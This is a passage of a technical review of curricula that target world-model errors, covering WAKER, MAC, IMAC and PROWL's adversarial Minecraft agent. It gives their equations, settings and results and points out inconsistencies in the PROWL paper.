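| Car Clean Up, sort | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Terrain Walker, walk | 749 | 818 | 900 | 909 | 513 | 631 |
| Terrain Hopper, hop | 279 | 342 | 492 | 484 | 94 | 137 |

The gains are largest in the worst case and in unseen environments, as expected from a method that concentrates on high errors. Average performance barely changes on these tasks, although over all 14 tasks WAKER-M had a small but statistically significant advantage on the average too. That advantage is a little surprising, because domain randomisation trains on exactly the distribution used to compute the average.

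The exceptions included stairs, which never occurred in training and where the hopping robot averaged 398 with WAKER-M and 404 with domain randomisation. WAKER-M generally beat WAKER-R, which fits the theory because the bound depends on the size of the largest error, not on how fast it is falling.

Rigter and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy by comparing predicted images with real ones and averaging the error over the worst 10% of trajectories. WAKER's models generally had lower errors than those trained with domain randomisation, much lower in the block-pushing domains and slightly lower on terrain. The policy scores followed the same pattern, which is good evidence that better predictions caused the better policies.

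The exploration policy mattered more than the choice of environments, because a well-chosen environment helps little if the agent never reaches the interesting parts of it. The scores above come from Plan2Explore, the policy that seeks out disagreement. Rigter and colleagues repeated the comparison with random actions, and the worst-case sorting score in Clean Up was 0.007 for WAKER-M and 0 for domain randomisation. Domain randomisation with Plan2Explore reached 0.40. On the hopping tasks, no method learned anything useful from random actions.

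Expert knowledge could sometimes replace the error estimates. One baseline drew 80% of its environments from a region the researchers considered most complex, and the rest at random. It matched WAKER on terrain, with a worst-case hopping score of 346 against 342, but scored 0.48 on sorting in Clean Up, against WAKER-M's 0.71.

In another experiment, one world model had to learn both Clean Up and Terrain Walker. Disagreement had a different scale in each domain, so Rigter and colleagues had to normalise it separately before comparing environments. A curriculum over very different worlds therefore seems to need a way to compare errors between them. With this normalisation, the worst-case walking score was 539 for WAKER-M and 499 for domain randomisation, a difference of about one standard deviation between training runs.

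### MAC: an adversary that edits the environment

WAKER varies a few parameters, such as terrain height. In *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Leonetti (2026) train an adversary to design whole layouts. Their method, MAC, works in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds with walls, doors, keys and lava.

A generator first produces an 8×8 grid of walls and empty cells. The adversary, which they call the editor, receives this grid and a map of the world model's errors from the previous round, cell by cell. In a single step it decides what to insert in each cell, for example a key, a door or lava, subject to a limit on the share of cells it may change. A random policy then acts in the edited grid, and the editor earns

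$$R = \lambda_{\text{err}} R_{\text{error}} + \lambda_{\text{val}} R_{\text{validity}} + \lambda_{\text{div}} R_{\text{diversity}}$$

The first term is the world model's mean squared error on the recorded trajectory. The second rewards solvable layouts, with a bonus for longer shortest paths, and gives a fixed penalty for unsolvable ones. The third measures how far the new layout is from the most similar earlier ones, comparing layouts by the output of a fixed, untrained network.

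PAIRED needs no solvability check because regret is zero in an impossible maze. Prediction error can still be high there, since an agent shut in a corner can produce transitions that the model predicts badly while the rest of the grid goes unexplored. Li and Leonetti therefore run a search algorithm on every layout to confirm that a path to the goal exists.

#### Protection against forgetting

As the editor changes its designs, the training data change too, and the world model could lose what it learned from earlier layouts. MAC keeps up to 500,000 old transitions and mixes some into each round of training. It also uses elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier:

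$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{ewc}}}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and $\theta_{\text{old},i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the previous round. The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's earlier predictions depended on that weight. If $F_i$ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, changing the first adds 100 times as much to the penalty as changing the second by the same amount, so the model learns new layouts mostly by changing the weights that mattered less.

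The world model is also designed to transfer between layouts. It receives only the cells around the agent and predicts how they change, so what it learns about opening a door in one layout applies in any other. Its loss weights changing cells 100 times as heavily as static background, which counteracts the low weight that an ordinary average gives to rare events.

#### Results and ablations

Li and Leonetti tested the model on 15 target tasks that were not in its training data, such as reaching a goal behind several closed doors, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They compared MAC with random edits of the same grids and with training directly on the target tasks, using random actions. MAC's prediction loss on the target tasks fell fastest. Random edits eventually reached a comparable loss but needed much more data. Training directly on the target tasks was the slowest, probably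 because an agent that acts at random seldom gets through several doors.

The loss on newly generated layouts helps explain the difference. After about 15,000 transitions, random layouts were easier for the model than the target tasks, so it could learn less from further random layouts. The editor's layouts were harder than the target tasks at first and later about equally hard.

Li and Leonetti then tested the method with parts removed. Without the map of earlier errors, the editor did almost as well, and a modest gap appeared only after about 15 rounds. Removing the diversity reward hurt most, because the editor kept returning to similar layouts, and the loss became higher and less stable.

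These ablations leave the central claim partly untested. No variant kept the validity and diversity rewards while dropping the error reward, and the random baseline had no reward. Since diversity made a large difference, some of MAC's advantage over random edits may come from varied layouts with long paths rather than from targeting errors. Li and Leonetti also measured only prediction loss and did not train policies inside the model.

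MAC's advantage over random generation shrank as the data grew, whereas WAKER's tended to widen, probably because MAC's problem is smaller. MiniGrid has few local interactions, and the experiments used a deterministic version without locked doors, so random layouts eventually show nearly everything that can happen. In WAKER's environments, terrain and pushed blocks vary continuously, and rare combinations may stay rare however long random sampling continues. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments measured different things. The small size of MAC's problem may also explain why its random policy works, since an 8×8 grid can be explored by chance, whereas random actions nearly ruined WAKER's results.

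### The reverse arrangement: a curriculum inside the model

WAKER and MAC select real environments to improve a world model. Other researchers train the model first, then run the curriculum inside it to improve an agent. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, did this with a method called IMAC on seven Procgen games. For each game, they trained a diffusion world model on one million transitions from expert, mediocre and random players on 200 levels, then froze it.

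A learned model has no list of levels to choose from, so IMAC defines a level as a recorded starting state plus a number of steps to imagine. Half of the time it picks a random start and a random length, and the other half it replays a start with a high score, following Prioritized Level Replay. To score a start, IMAC works backwards through the imagined episode of $T$ steps and keeps a running total $G_t$ of the positive TD errors:

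$$G_t = \max(\delta_t, 0) + \gamma\lambda\, G_{t+1}, \qquad \mathrm{score} = \frac{G_0 + G_1 + \dots + G_T}{T}$$

The total is zero beyond the last step, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight of later errors fades. Unlike the original score, this one counts only positive TD errors, which occur when the outcome is better than the agent estimated.

The agents then played unseen levels of the real games. IMAC averaged 4.99 across the seven games, and agents that trained in the same world model with random starts and lengths averaged 4.03. IMAC scored higher in every game, by 16% to 41%, but each method had only three training runs. In each game, the agents with random starts scored within 0.3 points of the best method that used no world model, so most of IMAC's advantage over methods without a world model seems to come from the curriculum.

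Because the world model is frozen, the curriculum cannot correct its mistakes and may even favor them. If the model wrongly predicts a reward after some starting state, the imagined return exceeds the agent's value estimate, the TD error is positive, and IMAC replays that state more often. Imagined episodes in the comparison with random lengths lasted only 5 to 22 steps, which leaves errors little time to grow. The results on real levels show that any exploitation of model errors did not cancel the gains.

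*Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, addresses this kind of exploitation by applying environment design inside the world model. It reports benefits with both sparse and plentiful recordings.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the world model itself the adversary. The policy learns to maximise its return while the model changes, within a constraint, to minimise it. The resulting policies beat a range of existing methods on 12 simulated robot tasks with added noise and three fusion reactor control tasks. This aim is nearly the opposite of WAKER's, because the model is changed to make the policy cautious rather than to make predictions more accurate.

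## How does an adversarial agent train a diffusion world model?

WAKER and MAC choose or build the environments in which an agent gathers data. PROWL, which Güzel and colleagues at University College London and the world-model company Odyssey published in May 2026, changes how the agent behaves instead. It takes its Minecraft worlds from a plain sequence of seeds and rewards the agent when a video diffusion model predicts its play badly. The model then trains on the recordings, which show what really happened in the game and so supply the correct outcome for each failed prediction. Hawke (2026), in *Introducing PROWL-1*, suggests that physics simulators and tests with real robots could replace the game.

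### Phase 1: a video generator that reads actions as text

The world model began as the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, a general video generator described in *Wan* (2025). An encoder compresses four frames at a time. At PROWL's resolution of 480 × 832 pixels, this gives a grid of 60 × 104 cells with 16 numbers each, or 99,840 numbers in place of 4.8 million. A transformer network then removes noise from the compressed video by flow matching. Each of its 30 layers contains self-attention, which relates parts of the video to each other, and cross-attention, which relates them to a text prompt. A separate language model, umT5, turns the prompt into vectors.

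Güzel and colleagues replace the text prompt with the player's actions. They write the keys and mouse movement for each frame as words, such as "forward jump look(up,left)", and shorten repeats, so several frames might become "forward x3 | jump | idle". Wan could already generate videos from text, so the model needed no new input channel.

This choice may reduce precision. The example gives the direction of a camera movement but no angle. If all the strings leave out the angle, the model can only estimate from earlier frames whether the camera turns 5 degrees or 40. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in a later Minecraft system by giving each latent frame a code for one of 45 combinations of keys and camera movements, along with the camera's position and angle.

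The Phase 1 recordings came from BASALT, a dataset of people playing set tasks in MineRL, and covered only the cave-finding task. Güzel and colleagues trained all 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps with diffusion forcing, keeping the encoder, the decoder and umT5 fixed. They compared checkpoints every 2,000 steps and kept the last, which had the best LPIPS.

The resulting model generates 12 video frames, or three latent frames, at a time. Its window has 21 latent frames, about four seconds of play. The history comes first, with 5% noise, followed by the three latent frames that the model has to predict. Pure noise fills any slots left over, as it did for hidden future frames in training. Generation takes 20 denoising steps, and at each step the network computes one direction with the action text $c$ and one with no text, $\varnothing$:

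$$v = v_\theta(\varnothing) + 1.5\,\big(v_\theta(c) - v_\theta(\varnothing)\big)$$

This technique, classifier-free guidance, increases the effect of the actions by 50%. Fine-tuning omits the text from 10% of the examples so that the network also learns to predict without it.

### Phase 2: the loop

The agent begins as a copy of the frozen reference policy, which comes from OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) project. PROWL then repeats these steps.

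1. The agent plays one episode, and the game records what happens.
2. The world model receives the opening frames and the agent's actions and predicts the rest. Comparing its video with the recording gives the trajectory's errors and a score.
3. The trajectory enters a buffer of 256. If the buffer is full, the trajectory with the lowest score drops out.
4. The agent receives its reward, all at the end of the episode.
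5. After every 16 episodes, reinforcement learning updates the agent.
6. After every 24 iterations, the world model trains on a mixture of buffer trajectories and human play. The updated model then predicts every trajectory in the buffer again, and the scores change accordingly.

As an objective, this is a game between the world model's weights $\theta$ and the agent's weights $\phi$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big] - c_{\text{kl}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

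Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the model's error on trajectory $\tau$, $\pi_\phi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The KL penalty, with weight $c_{\text{kl}}$, is the behavioural anchor and affects only the agent. The agent is trained to raise the error, and the model is trained to lower it.

The world model minimises the ordinary flow-matching loss on trajectories where $R_\theta$ was high, so in practice the game changes only its training data. Minimising $R_\theta$ directly would require backpropagating through 20 denoising steps.

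The matched-compute baseline follows the same schedule but skips the agent's updates, so all its data come from the reference policy. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline keeps the scoring and the buffer. It therefore trains on the hardest moments of ordinary play, and any advantage PROWL has over it comes from the agent's learning.

*The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026) outlines a successor in which the adversary would look for strategic weaknesses in a team of agents instead of visual errors in the model.

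These are the main settings for Phase 2:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| World model's learning rate | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Training steps per world-model update | 500 to 1,024 |
| Share of human play in each update | 50% |
| Agent's learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Agent's discount factor | 0.99 |
| Anchor weight $c_{\text{kl}}$ | 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
| Flow weight $\lambda$ | 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 |
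| Weight on staleness in replay | 0.1 |
| Hardware for world-model training | 7 Nvidia H200 GPUs |

Güzel and colleagues varied the anchor weight with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25, and tried the two smaller values of $\lambda$ with the anchor weight fixed at 1.0.

### Two measures of error

Written as a formula, the latent prediction error is

$$R^{\text{lat}}(\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} (\hat z_j - z_j)^2}$$

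where $D$ counts all the numbers in the predicted latent frames. One chunk of three latent frames has 299,520. The measure does not record where the error is. A prediction that is off by 0.63 everywhere scores the same as one that is off by 2 in a tenth of the picture and perfect in the rest.

The action-following error compares motion instead of appearance. Optical flow assigns to each pixel an arrow that shows how far and in which direction it moves between one frame and the next. Let $F(o_t, o_{t+1})$ be the arrows for two neighbouring frames. The error is the average distance between the tips of the predicted and true arrows:

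$$R^{\text{afs}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T\,|P|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{p\in P} \big\| F(\hat o_t, \hat o_{t+1})_p - F(o_t, o_{t+1})_p \big\|_2$$

where $P$ is the set of pixels and $T$ the number of frame pairs. The paper calls it AFS-EPE, for action-following score and endpoint error. When the player turns right, the whole scene should slide left. If the model freezes or turns the wrong way, the arrows disagree and the error is large, however good each frame looks.

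Miao and colleagues instead reconstruct the camera's path from the generated video and compare it with the path that the actions should produce. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *WorldMark* because the reconstruction software assumes a rigid scene, which a failing world model often does not produce. Their own benchmark uses optical flow.

Flow has weaknesses too. The endpoint error mixes up speed and direction, and it grows with the amount of motion. Here are some invented cases for a single pixel, with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows alongside:

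| True motion | Predicted motion | Endpoint error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels left | 5 pixels left | 5.0 | 1 |
| 10 pixels left | 10 pixels, 30° off course | 5.2 | 0.87 |
| 10 pixels left | 10 pixels right | 20.0 | −1 |
| 2 pixels left | 2 pixels right | 4.0 | −1 |

Flow error is lower when the model reverses the direction of a small movement than when it predicts a large movement at half its true speed. An agent rewarded for high flow error therefore has an incentive to move the camera fast.

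Other work reports direction separately. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses the same endpoint formula on robot videos and adds the cosine to measure direction. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same actions in a world model and in the game engine Unity, and measured both the cosine and a relative endpoint error. In a scene with falling dominoes, Google's Project Genie and another model, LingBot-World, both had a cosine of 0.98, but their relative errors were 0.44 and 0.34. Both models therefore moved in nearly the right direction, and the remaining error was mostly in distance.

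A world model can also get the motion right but its consequences wrong. Project Genie got the full chain of events in the domino scene right in only 3 of 15 runs, as judged by an AI model. The action-following error works well for checking whether the view turned when the player turned, but less well for checking whether a block broke, since that may change only a few pixels.

The arrows are also estimates, made by SEA-RAFT, a neural network by Wang, Lipson and Deng (2024). They explain that a pixel's motion can become unpredictable when something covers the pixel, and they found that such ambiguous cases dominated the error in the ten examples with the largest errors in a standard dataset. In a fast turn, part of the scene leaves the screen in every frame, so the action-following error is probably least reliable on the fast movements that raise it most.

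### A turn that the appearance metrics miss

Güzel and colleagues support the flow term with one example in their appendix. The reference policy walks forward and left while swinging the camera, and two models receive the same actions: the Phase 1 model and a PROWL model with an anchor weight of 1.0 and a flow weight of 0.10. During the three frames with the heaviest movement, the two models are nearly tied on latent prediction error, LPIPS and SSIM (a measure of similarity in local brightness and contrast), with the Phase 1 model briefly ahead on SSIM. But the Phase 1 model's flow errors are 37 to 61 pixels, while PROWL's are 21 to 32, and the Phase 1 errors are two to three times as large over most of the stretch. The arrows in the Phase 1 model's video point in incoherent directions, while PROWL's roughly follow the true ones.

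A model that lags behind a turn can still show plausible grass and trees in plausible places, so metrics that average over the whole picture give it a good score. The appearance metrics separate the two models later, once the early motion errors have led to visibly different views. This delay matters for PROWL because it scores predictions of only 12 to 24 frames, so an episode can end before a wrong turn has much effect on the latent error.

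This is a single trajectory, which Güzel and colleagues presumably chose because it makes the point well. Xu and colleagues found something similar across ten models and 500 test cases. The model with the best-looking frames followed movement commands the least accurately and the most slowly. Neither result shows how much the flow term helps in PROWL's training, since Güzel and colleagues did not run a version without it.

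### The trajectory score

The score combines both errors with the model's recent progress:

$$s(\tau) = z_{\mathcal B}\big(R^{\text{lat}}\big) + \lambda\, z_{\mathcal B}\big(R^{\text{afs}}\big) + \beta\,\Delta R^{\text{lat}}$$

The function $z_{\mathcal B}$ subtracts the buffer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without this normalization, flow errors of around 28 pixels would far outweigh latent errors of around 0.65. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is the change in latent error since the previous scoring.

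Take an invented trajectory with a latent error of 0.90, in a buffer where the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.10. It is 2 standard deviations above the mean. Its flow error is 34 pixels, where the mean is 28 and the standard deviation 6, so it is 1 above. Its latent error was 0.95 at the last scoring, so it has fallen by 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$,

$$s = 2 + 0.25 \times 1 - 0.05 = 2.20$$

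If the error had risen by 0.05 instead, because the model was forgetting, the score would be 2.30.

The last term lowers the priority of anything the model is learning. Hawke's reason is that the curriculum should move on to harder, unresolved failures as the model solves the easier ones. WAKER-R instead favours environments where the error is falling. It is not obvious that PROWL has the better rule, because falling error is a sign that there is something to learn, while a high error that never falls could come from a case the model finds hard or one it cannot learn at all.

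The change in error also stays in its raw units. Güzel and colleagues justify this with pilot runs of 200 iterations, in which its standard deviation was within a factor of two of the flow term's. The flow term has a standard deviation of 0.25 at the default weight, so that of the change in error was between 0.125 and 0.5. This is large relative to the error itself, which averages 0.5 to 1 in the paper's tests. As the latent errors change less later in training, this term will shrink while the other two keep their size.

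### The buffer

Keeping the scores current takes a lot of compute. Each predicted chunk needs 40 network passes (20 denoising steps with two passes each), so rescoring the full buffer of 256 trajectories takes at least 10,240. A small buffer reduces this work and keeps training focused, since a larger one would retain more trajectories that the model already predicts fairly well. But 256 trajectories of 24 frames, the window that the paper uses to classify the agent's behaviour, amount to only about five minutes of play. One new trajectory arrives per iteration, so replacing the whole buffer takes more than ten world-model updates.

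Training samples high-scoring trajectories more often, with a small weight on staleness, as in Prioritized Level Replay. The scores can be negative, so a reimplementation must convert them into probabilities, most simply by ranking them.

Miao and colleagues built a cheaper buffer of 96 trajectories. Each one keeps the score from the time of its collection, which takes a single network pass at one fixed noise level. In place of rescoring, they count how often the model has trained on a trajectory and lower its priority accordingly:

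$$\tilde p = p \cdot \max\!\left(0.01,\; 1 - \frac{n}{6}\right)$$

where $p$ is the original score and $n$ the number of uses. A trajectory with a score of 0.8 drops to 0.4 after three uses, and leaves the buffer before a fresh one with 0.5. This assumes that three uses teach the model about the same amount whatever the trajectory. PROWL measures what the model has learned, which is more accurate and far more expensive.

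### The behavioural anchor

PROWL updates the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode, because the error is measured over the whole trajectory. PPO then has to estimate which actions contributed to that reward.

The anchor keeps the agent from finding errors by acting in ways no player would. With a weak anchor, the agent learned to thrash the camera, which raised the model's error but gave it little to learn. A strong anchor keeps the agent close to ordinary play, so the errors it finds are more likely to come up when people use the model. An infinitely strong anchor would turn PROWL into the matched-compute baseline.

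The penalty applies to the agent's choice of action in each state, not to the states it reaches, so the agent can reach unusual states through a series of fairly normal actions. This is roughly what the method needs. The penalty also keeps the agent close to human play only to the extent that the reference policy plays like a human. The checkpoint's name, "rl-from-early-game-2x", indicates that it was trained further with reinforcement learning after learning from videos, so it may play differently from the people in the BASALT recordings.

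*RIWANav* (2026), a system for navigating city streets, restricts the training data instead of anchoring the policy. It has recorded video and no simulator, so nobody knows what the camera would have shown if the agent had taken a very different action. To keep the data correct, it trains its world model only on proposed actions close to what the expert did in the recording, and prioritizes those that are new to the original policy or badly predicted. PROWL can use any action the agent takes, because Minecraft shows the result, and it anchors the policy to keep the data relevant.

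### Updating the world model

In each update, half of the examples come from the buffer and half from human play. In the invented dataset from earlier, falling sand makes up 0.1% of the frames. If the agent discovers that the model predicts sand badly and fills half of the buffer with it, sand makes up a quarter of the training examples, 250 times its original share. The human clips are included so that the model does not forget ordinary play. MAC mixes in old transitions for the same reason.

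The paper lists seven passes through the buffer per update. Each pass covers 256 trajectories and an equal number of human clips, so on seven GPUs with one example each, an update takes 512 steps, just above the minimum of 500. A trajectory that stays in the buffer for ten updates is used about 70 times. Without the human clips, the model would train only on the same few minutes of video.

Phase 2 changes only the layers through which actions enter the model. Each of the 30 cross-attention layers has four matrices of 1,536 × 1,536 numbers, which makes

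$$30 \times 4 \times 1{,}536^2 \approx 283 \text{ million}$$

parameters, or about a fifth of the model. A small adapter that connects umT5 to the transformer also trains. Everything else stays frozen, including the self-attention layers that relate the parts of the picture to each other. This protects what the model learned in Phase 1 from a small and peculiar set of new examples. It also directs the training at the failure that PROWL mainly targets, a model that ignores or misreads its actions. The drawback is that PROWL is probably less able to teach the model about things it has never seen, such as the look of the Nether, because the frozen layers hold most of its knowledge of appearance.

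The agent and the model take turns because the agent's reward depends on the model, so changing the model after every episode would keep changing the reward. The appendix describes frequent agent updates and infrequent model updates. However, the settings give one agent update per 16 episodes and one model update per 24 iterations, and an iteration in the published algorithm is one episode. The agent therefore gets only one or two updates against each version of the model. In one of every three 16-episode batches, the model also changes halfway through, so half of the rewards come from the old model and half from the new one.

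Miao and colleagues smooth this out by scoring with a slowly moving average of the model's weights. Their system tries eight random actions from the same state and picks one by difficulty, without a learned adversary. They report that always picking the hardest action made training unstable, so they pair visually difficult scenes with easier actions and visually easy scenes with harder ones. PROWL has no such balancing rule and relies on the anchor, the human clips and the frozen layers for stability.

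### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The agent's reward is the full trajectory score in the main text, but only the latent prediction error in the appendix's loop description and algorithm.

If the reward is the full score, the agent seeks out motion that the world model predicts wrongly, and changing the flow weight $\lambda$ changes how the agent plays. The reward is also relative to the buffer, so as the buffer fills with hard trajectories, the agent has to find harder ones to earn the same reward. The progress term would presumably be zero for a new trajectory, which has no earlier score to compare with.

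If the reward is the latent error, $\lambda$ only affects which trajectories stay in the buffer and how often the model trains on them. The agent would not be directly rewarded for finding failures like the wrong turn in the appendix example, where the latent errors were nearly equal. But according to the appendix, the adversary could not detect such failures without the flow term, which makes sense only if the flow term is part of the reward.

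The choice also affects the strength of the anchor. Scores in standard deviations vary by about 1 across trajectories, while raw latent errors vary by much less. The same $c_{\text{kl}}$ would therefore hold the agent more tightly under the appendix's version, unless the code rescales rewards before each update, as many PPO implementations do. Anyone rebuilding PROWL will probably need to tune $c_{\text{kl}}$ again.

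The paper also writes the KL penalty in both directions. The algorithm in the appendix has $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ appears elsewhere. Suppose that in some state the reference policy spins the camera with probability 0.001 and the agent does so with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.76$$

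$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi) = 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.5} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The penalty for spinning is four times as large in the first version. If the reference policy's probability of spinning fell to one in a million, the first penalty would rise to 6.2 and the second would stay at about 0.69. The second penalty instead grows without limit when the agent stops doing things that the reference policy does often, such as walking forward.

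The first version fits the anchor's stated purpose of preventing unnatural actions. The version in the appendix's algorithm keeps the agent's range of actions broad but applies only a limited penalty for adding a bizarre one. If the experiments used that version, that may partly explain why a weak anchor failed to stop the camera-thrashing.

Two smaller discrepancies matter for reimplementing the method. The appendix lists LPIPS among the errors in the score, but the formula has no such term. The table of settings also gives each scored rollout two chunks of history and two predicted chunks, which it lists as 12 + 12 frames. At 12 frames per chunk, it should be 24 + 24. With 12 + 12 frames, the model predicts a single chunk from true history, so the agent gets no reward for errors that build up when the model predicts from its own output.

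## What do the Minecraft experiments show?

In every test that Güzel and colleagues report, the world model trained with PROWL made smaller errors than the matched-compute baseline. Most of the margins are a few per cent, and each setting had only one training run. On new tasks, the baseline achieved about 72% of PROWL's improvement in predicting motion. How far to trust the remaining margin depends on the recordings, the reference player and the choice of test clips.

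### MineRL, BASALT and VPT

MineRL is a software environment in which a program can play Minecraft. Version 1.0 runs Minecraft 1.16.5, according to *MineDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that follow written instructions. Twenty times a second, the program receives the image a human player would see and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It also has to use the mouse in the menus where players craft tools.

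BASALT is a series of MineRL competitions whose tasks are hard to specify with a reward function. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 361 hours of human demonstrations of the four BASALT tasks, or 26 million frames, each recorded with the player's key presses and mouse movement.

| Task | What the player has to do | Hours | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave | 91 | 60 seconds |
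| MakeWaterfall | Create a waterfall and photograph it | 97 | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a house and herd two matching animals into it | 89 | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village | 85 | 391 seconds |

FindCave consists mainly of moving around. Milani and colleagues, who use right-clicks as a rough count of the blocks a player places, found about 180 right-clicks per episode in BuildVillageHouse and 20 to 40 in the waterfall and pen tasks. A model trained only on FindCave therefore gets many examples of landscape and few of building.

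PROWL's agent comes from OpenAI's VPT project. Most Minecraft videos do not show which keys the player pressed, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first trained an inverse dynamics model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting a player's next action, because the model has access to later frames. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, and it got 90.6% of key presses right on held-out contractor play. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web videos and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

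"Video PreTraining (VPT)" refined a Minecraft policy on videos of people starting new worlds, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A KL penalty kept the agent close to its starting policy during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the agent forgot skills it would need later and never got past early items such as planks and crafting tables. With it, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

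PROWL's reference policy is probably an agent of this last kind. If so, the "ordinary play" that anchors the adversary is a ten-minute rush to collect wood, stone and iron, unlike the unhurried walking in the FindCave recordings. The matched-compute baseline trains on this play, so its training data also includes material that is new to the pretrained model.

### Why Minecraft, and what it leaves out

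Minecraft generates a new world from each random seed. *LoopNav* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether world models stay spatially consistent, uses the game partly for this variety. It also cites the footage available online and the ease of running many simulations in parallel.

For a study of unfamiliar trajectories, the number of possible actions also matters. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MineWorld*, a Minecraft world model from Microsoft Research, sort the ten most common key and button actions into groups. Three groups have three options each, such as forward, backward or neither. Another four actions are either on or off. The camera's movement falls into one of 11 ranges on each of two axes. A single frame can therefore have

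$$3^3 \times 2^4 \times 11^2 = 52{,}272$$

different inputs. Human recordings can contain only a tiny fraction of the sequences that these inputs allow, but the game will show the true outcome of any of them.

*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) argues that Minecraft presents many of the same challenges as robotics, because the agent moves through a varied and changing 3D world. But the game's images have no camera noise, its physics follows fixed rules, and a player breaks a block by holding down a button, without having to grip anything or judge a force. Outside a simulator, PROWL would also need a physical trial in every iteration.

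### The models and the held-out tasks

Güzel and colleagues compare the model pretrained on FindCave with the matched-compute baseline, which trained further on the reference policy's play, and with two PROWL runs. They expected the run with a moderate anchor (weight 1.0, flow weight 0.10) to find the widest variety of actions and so do best on new tasks. They expected the run with a strong anchor (weight 1.5, flow weight 0.25) to do best on hard cases close to normal play and on long rollouts.

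The main test uses 100 human clips from each of the three tasks that the models never trained on. In each clip, the model receives two chunks of true play, or 1.2 seconds, and predicts the next two. Güzel and colleagues also report results for the hardest quarter and hardest tenth of the clips, ranked by the pretrained model's latent prediction error. Flow error is the action-following error in pixels, and lower is better throughout.

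| Error | Clips | Pretrained | Baseline | PROWL, moderate anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | All 300 | 28.16 | 25.61 | 24.60 |
| Flow | Hardest 75 | 32.39 | 27.87 | 26.07 |
| Flow | Hardest 30 | 37.14 | 31.56 | 29.38 |
| Latent | All 300 | 0.6514 | 0.6446 | 0.6288 |
| Latent | Hardest 75 | 0.8804 | 0.8182 | 0.8102 |
| Latent | Hardest 30 | 0.9888 | 0.9173 | 0.9026 |
| LPIPS | All 300 | 0.5089 | 0.4990 | 0.4952 |
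| LPIPS | Hardest 75 | 0.6270 | 0.5935 | 0.5880 |
| LPIPS | Hardest 30 | 0.6717 | 0.6414 | 0.6333 |

PROWL cut the flow error by 3.56 pixels across all clips, and the baseline cut it by 2.55, or 72% as much. The ratio is about the same on the hardest quarter and the hardest tenth of clips. The adversary therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the improvement in motion accuracy, and extra fine-tuning accounts for the rest.

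Ordinary fine-tuning probably helped so much for two reasons. The reference policy's play added variety to the data of a model trained only on FindCave. The pretrained model may also have had room to improve, because its last checkpoint was still its best on LPIPS.

Clips from the three new tasks can still resemble the training data. A player who wants to make a waterfall, for example, first walks across a landscape, much as in FindCave. Nobody measured how far each clip lies from the training data, but the pretrained model's errors suggest a moderate shift. Its latent error was 0.5566 on held-out FindCave clips and 0.6514 on the new tasks, about 17% higher.

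### Do the gains grow on harder clips?

Güzel and colleagues write that the gap widens on the hardest subsets. Compared with the baseline, this holds for flow error and slightly for LPIPS, but not for latent error. The table shows how much lower PROWL's error is than the baseline's:

| Clips | Flow | Latent | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Hardest 75 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
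| Hardest 30 | 6.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The latent error on the 225 easier clips, calculated from the published averages, was 0.575 for the pretrained model, 0.587 for the baseline and 0.568 for PROWL. The baseline therefore got slightly worse on the easier clips and better on the hard ones. PROWL's advantage over the baseline in latent error was largest on the easier clips, at about 3%.

The baseline keeps the scoring and the buffer, so it still has a curriculum that concentrates on hard examples, which could produce this pattern. The way the hard clips were chosen could also produce it. A diffusion model starts each prediction from random noise, so a clip's error depends partly on chance. Some of the clips with the highest errors will just have been unlucky, and these will tend to have lower errors the next time even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

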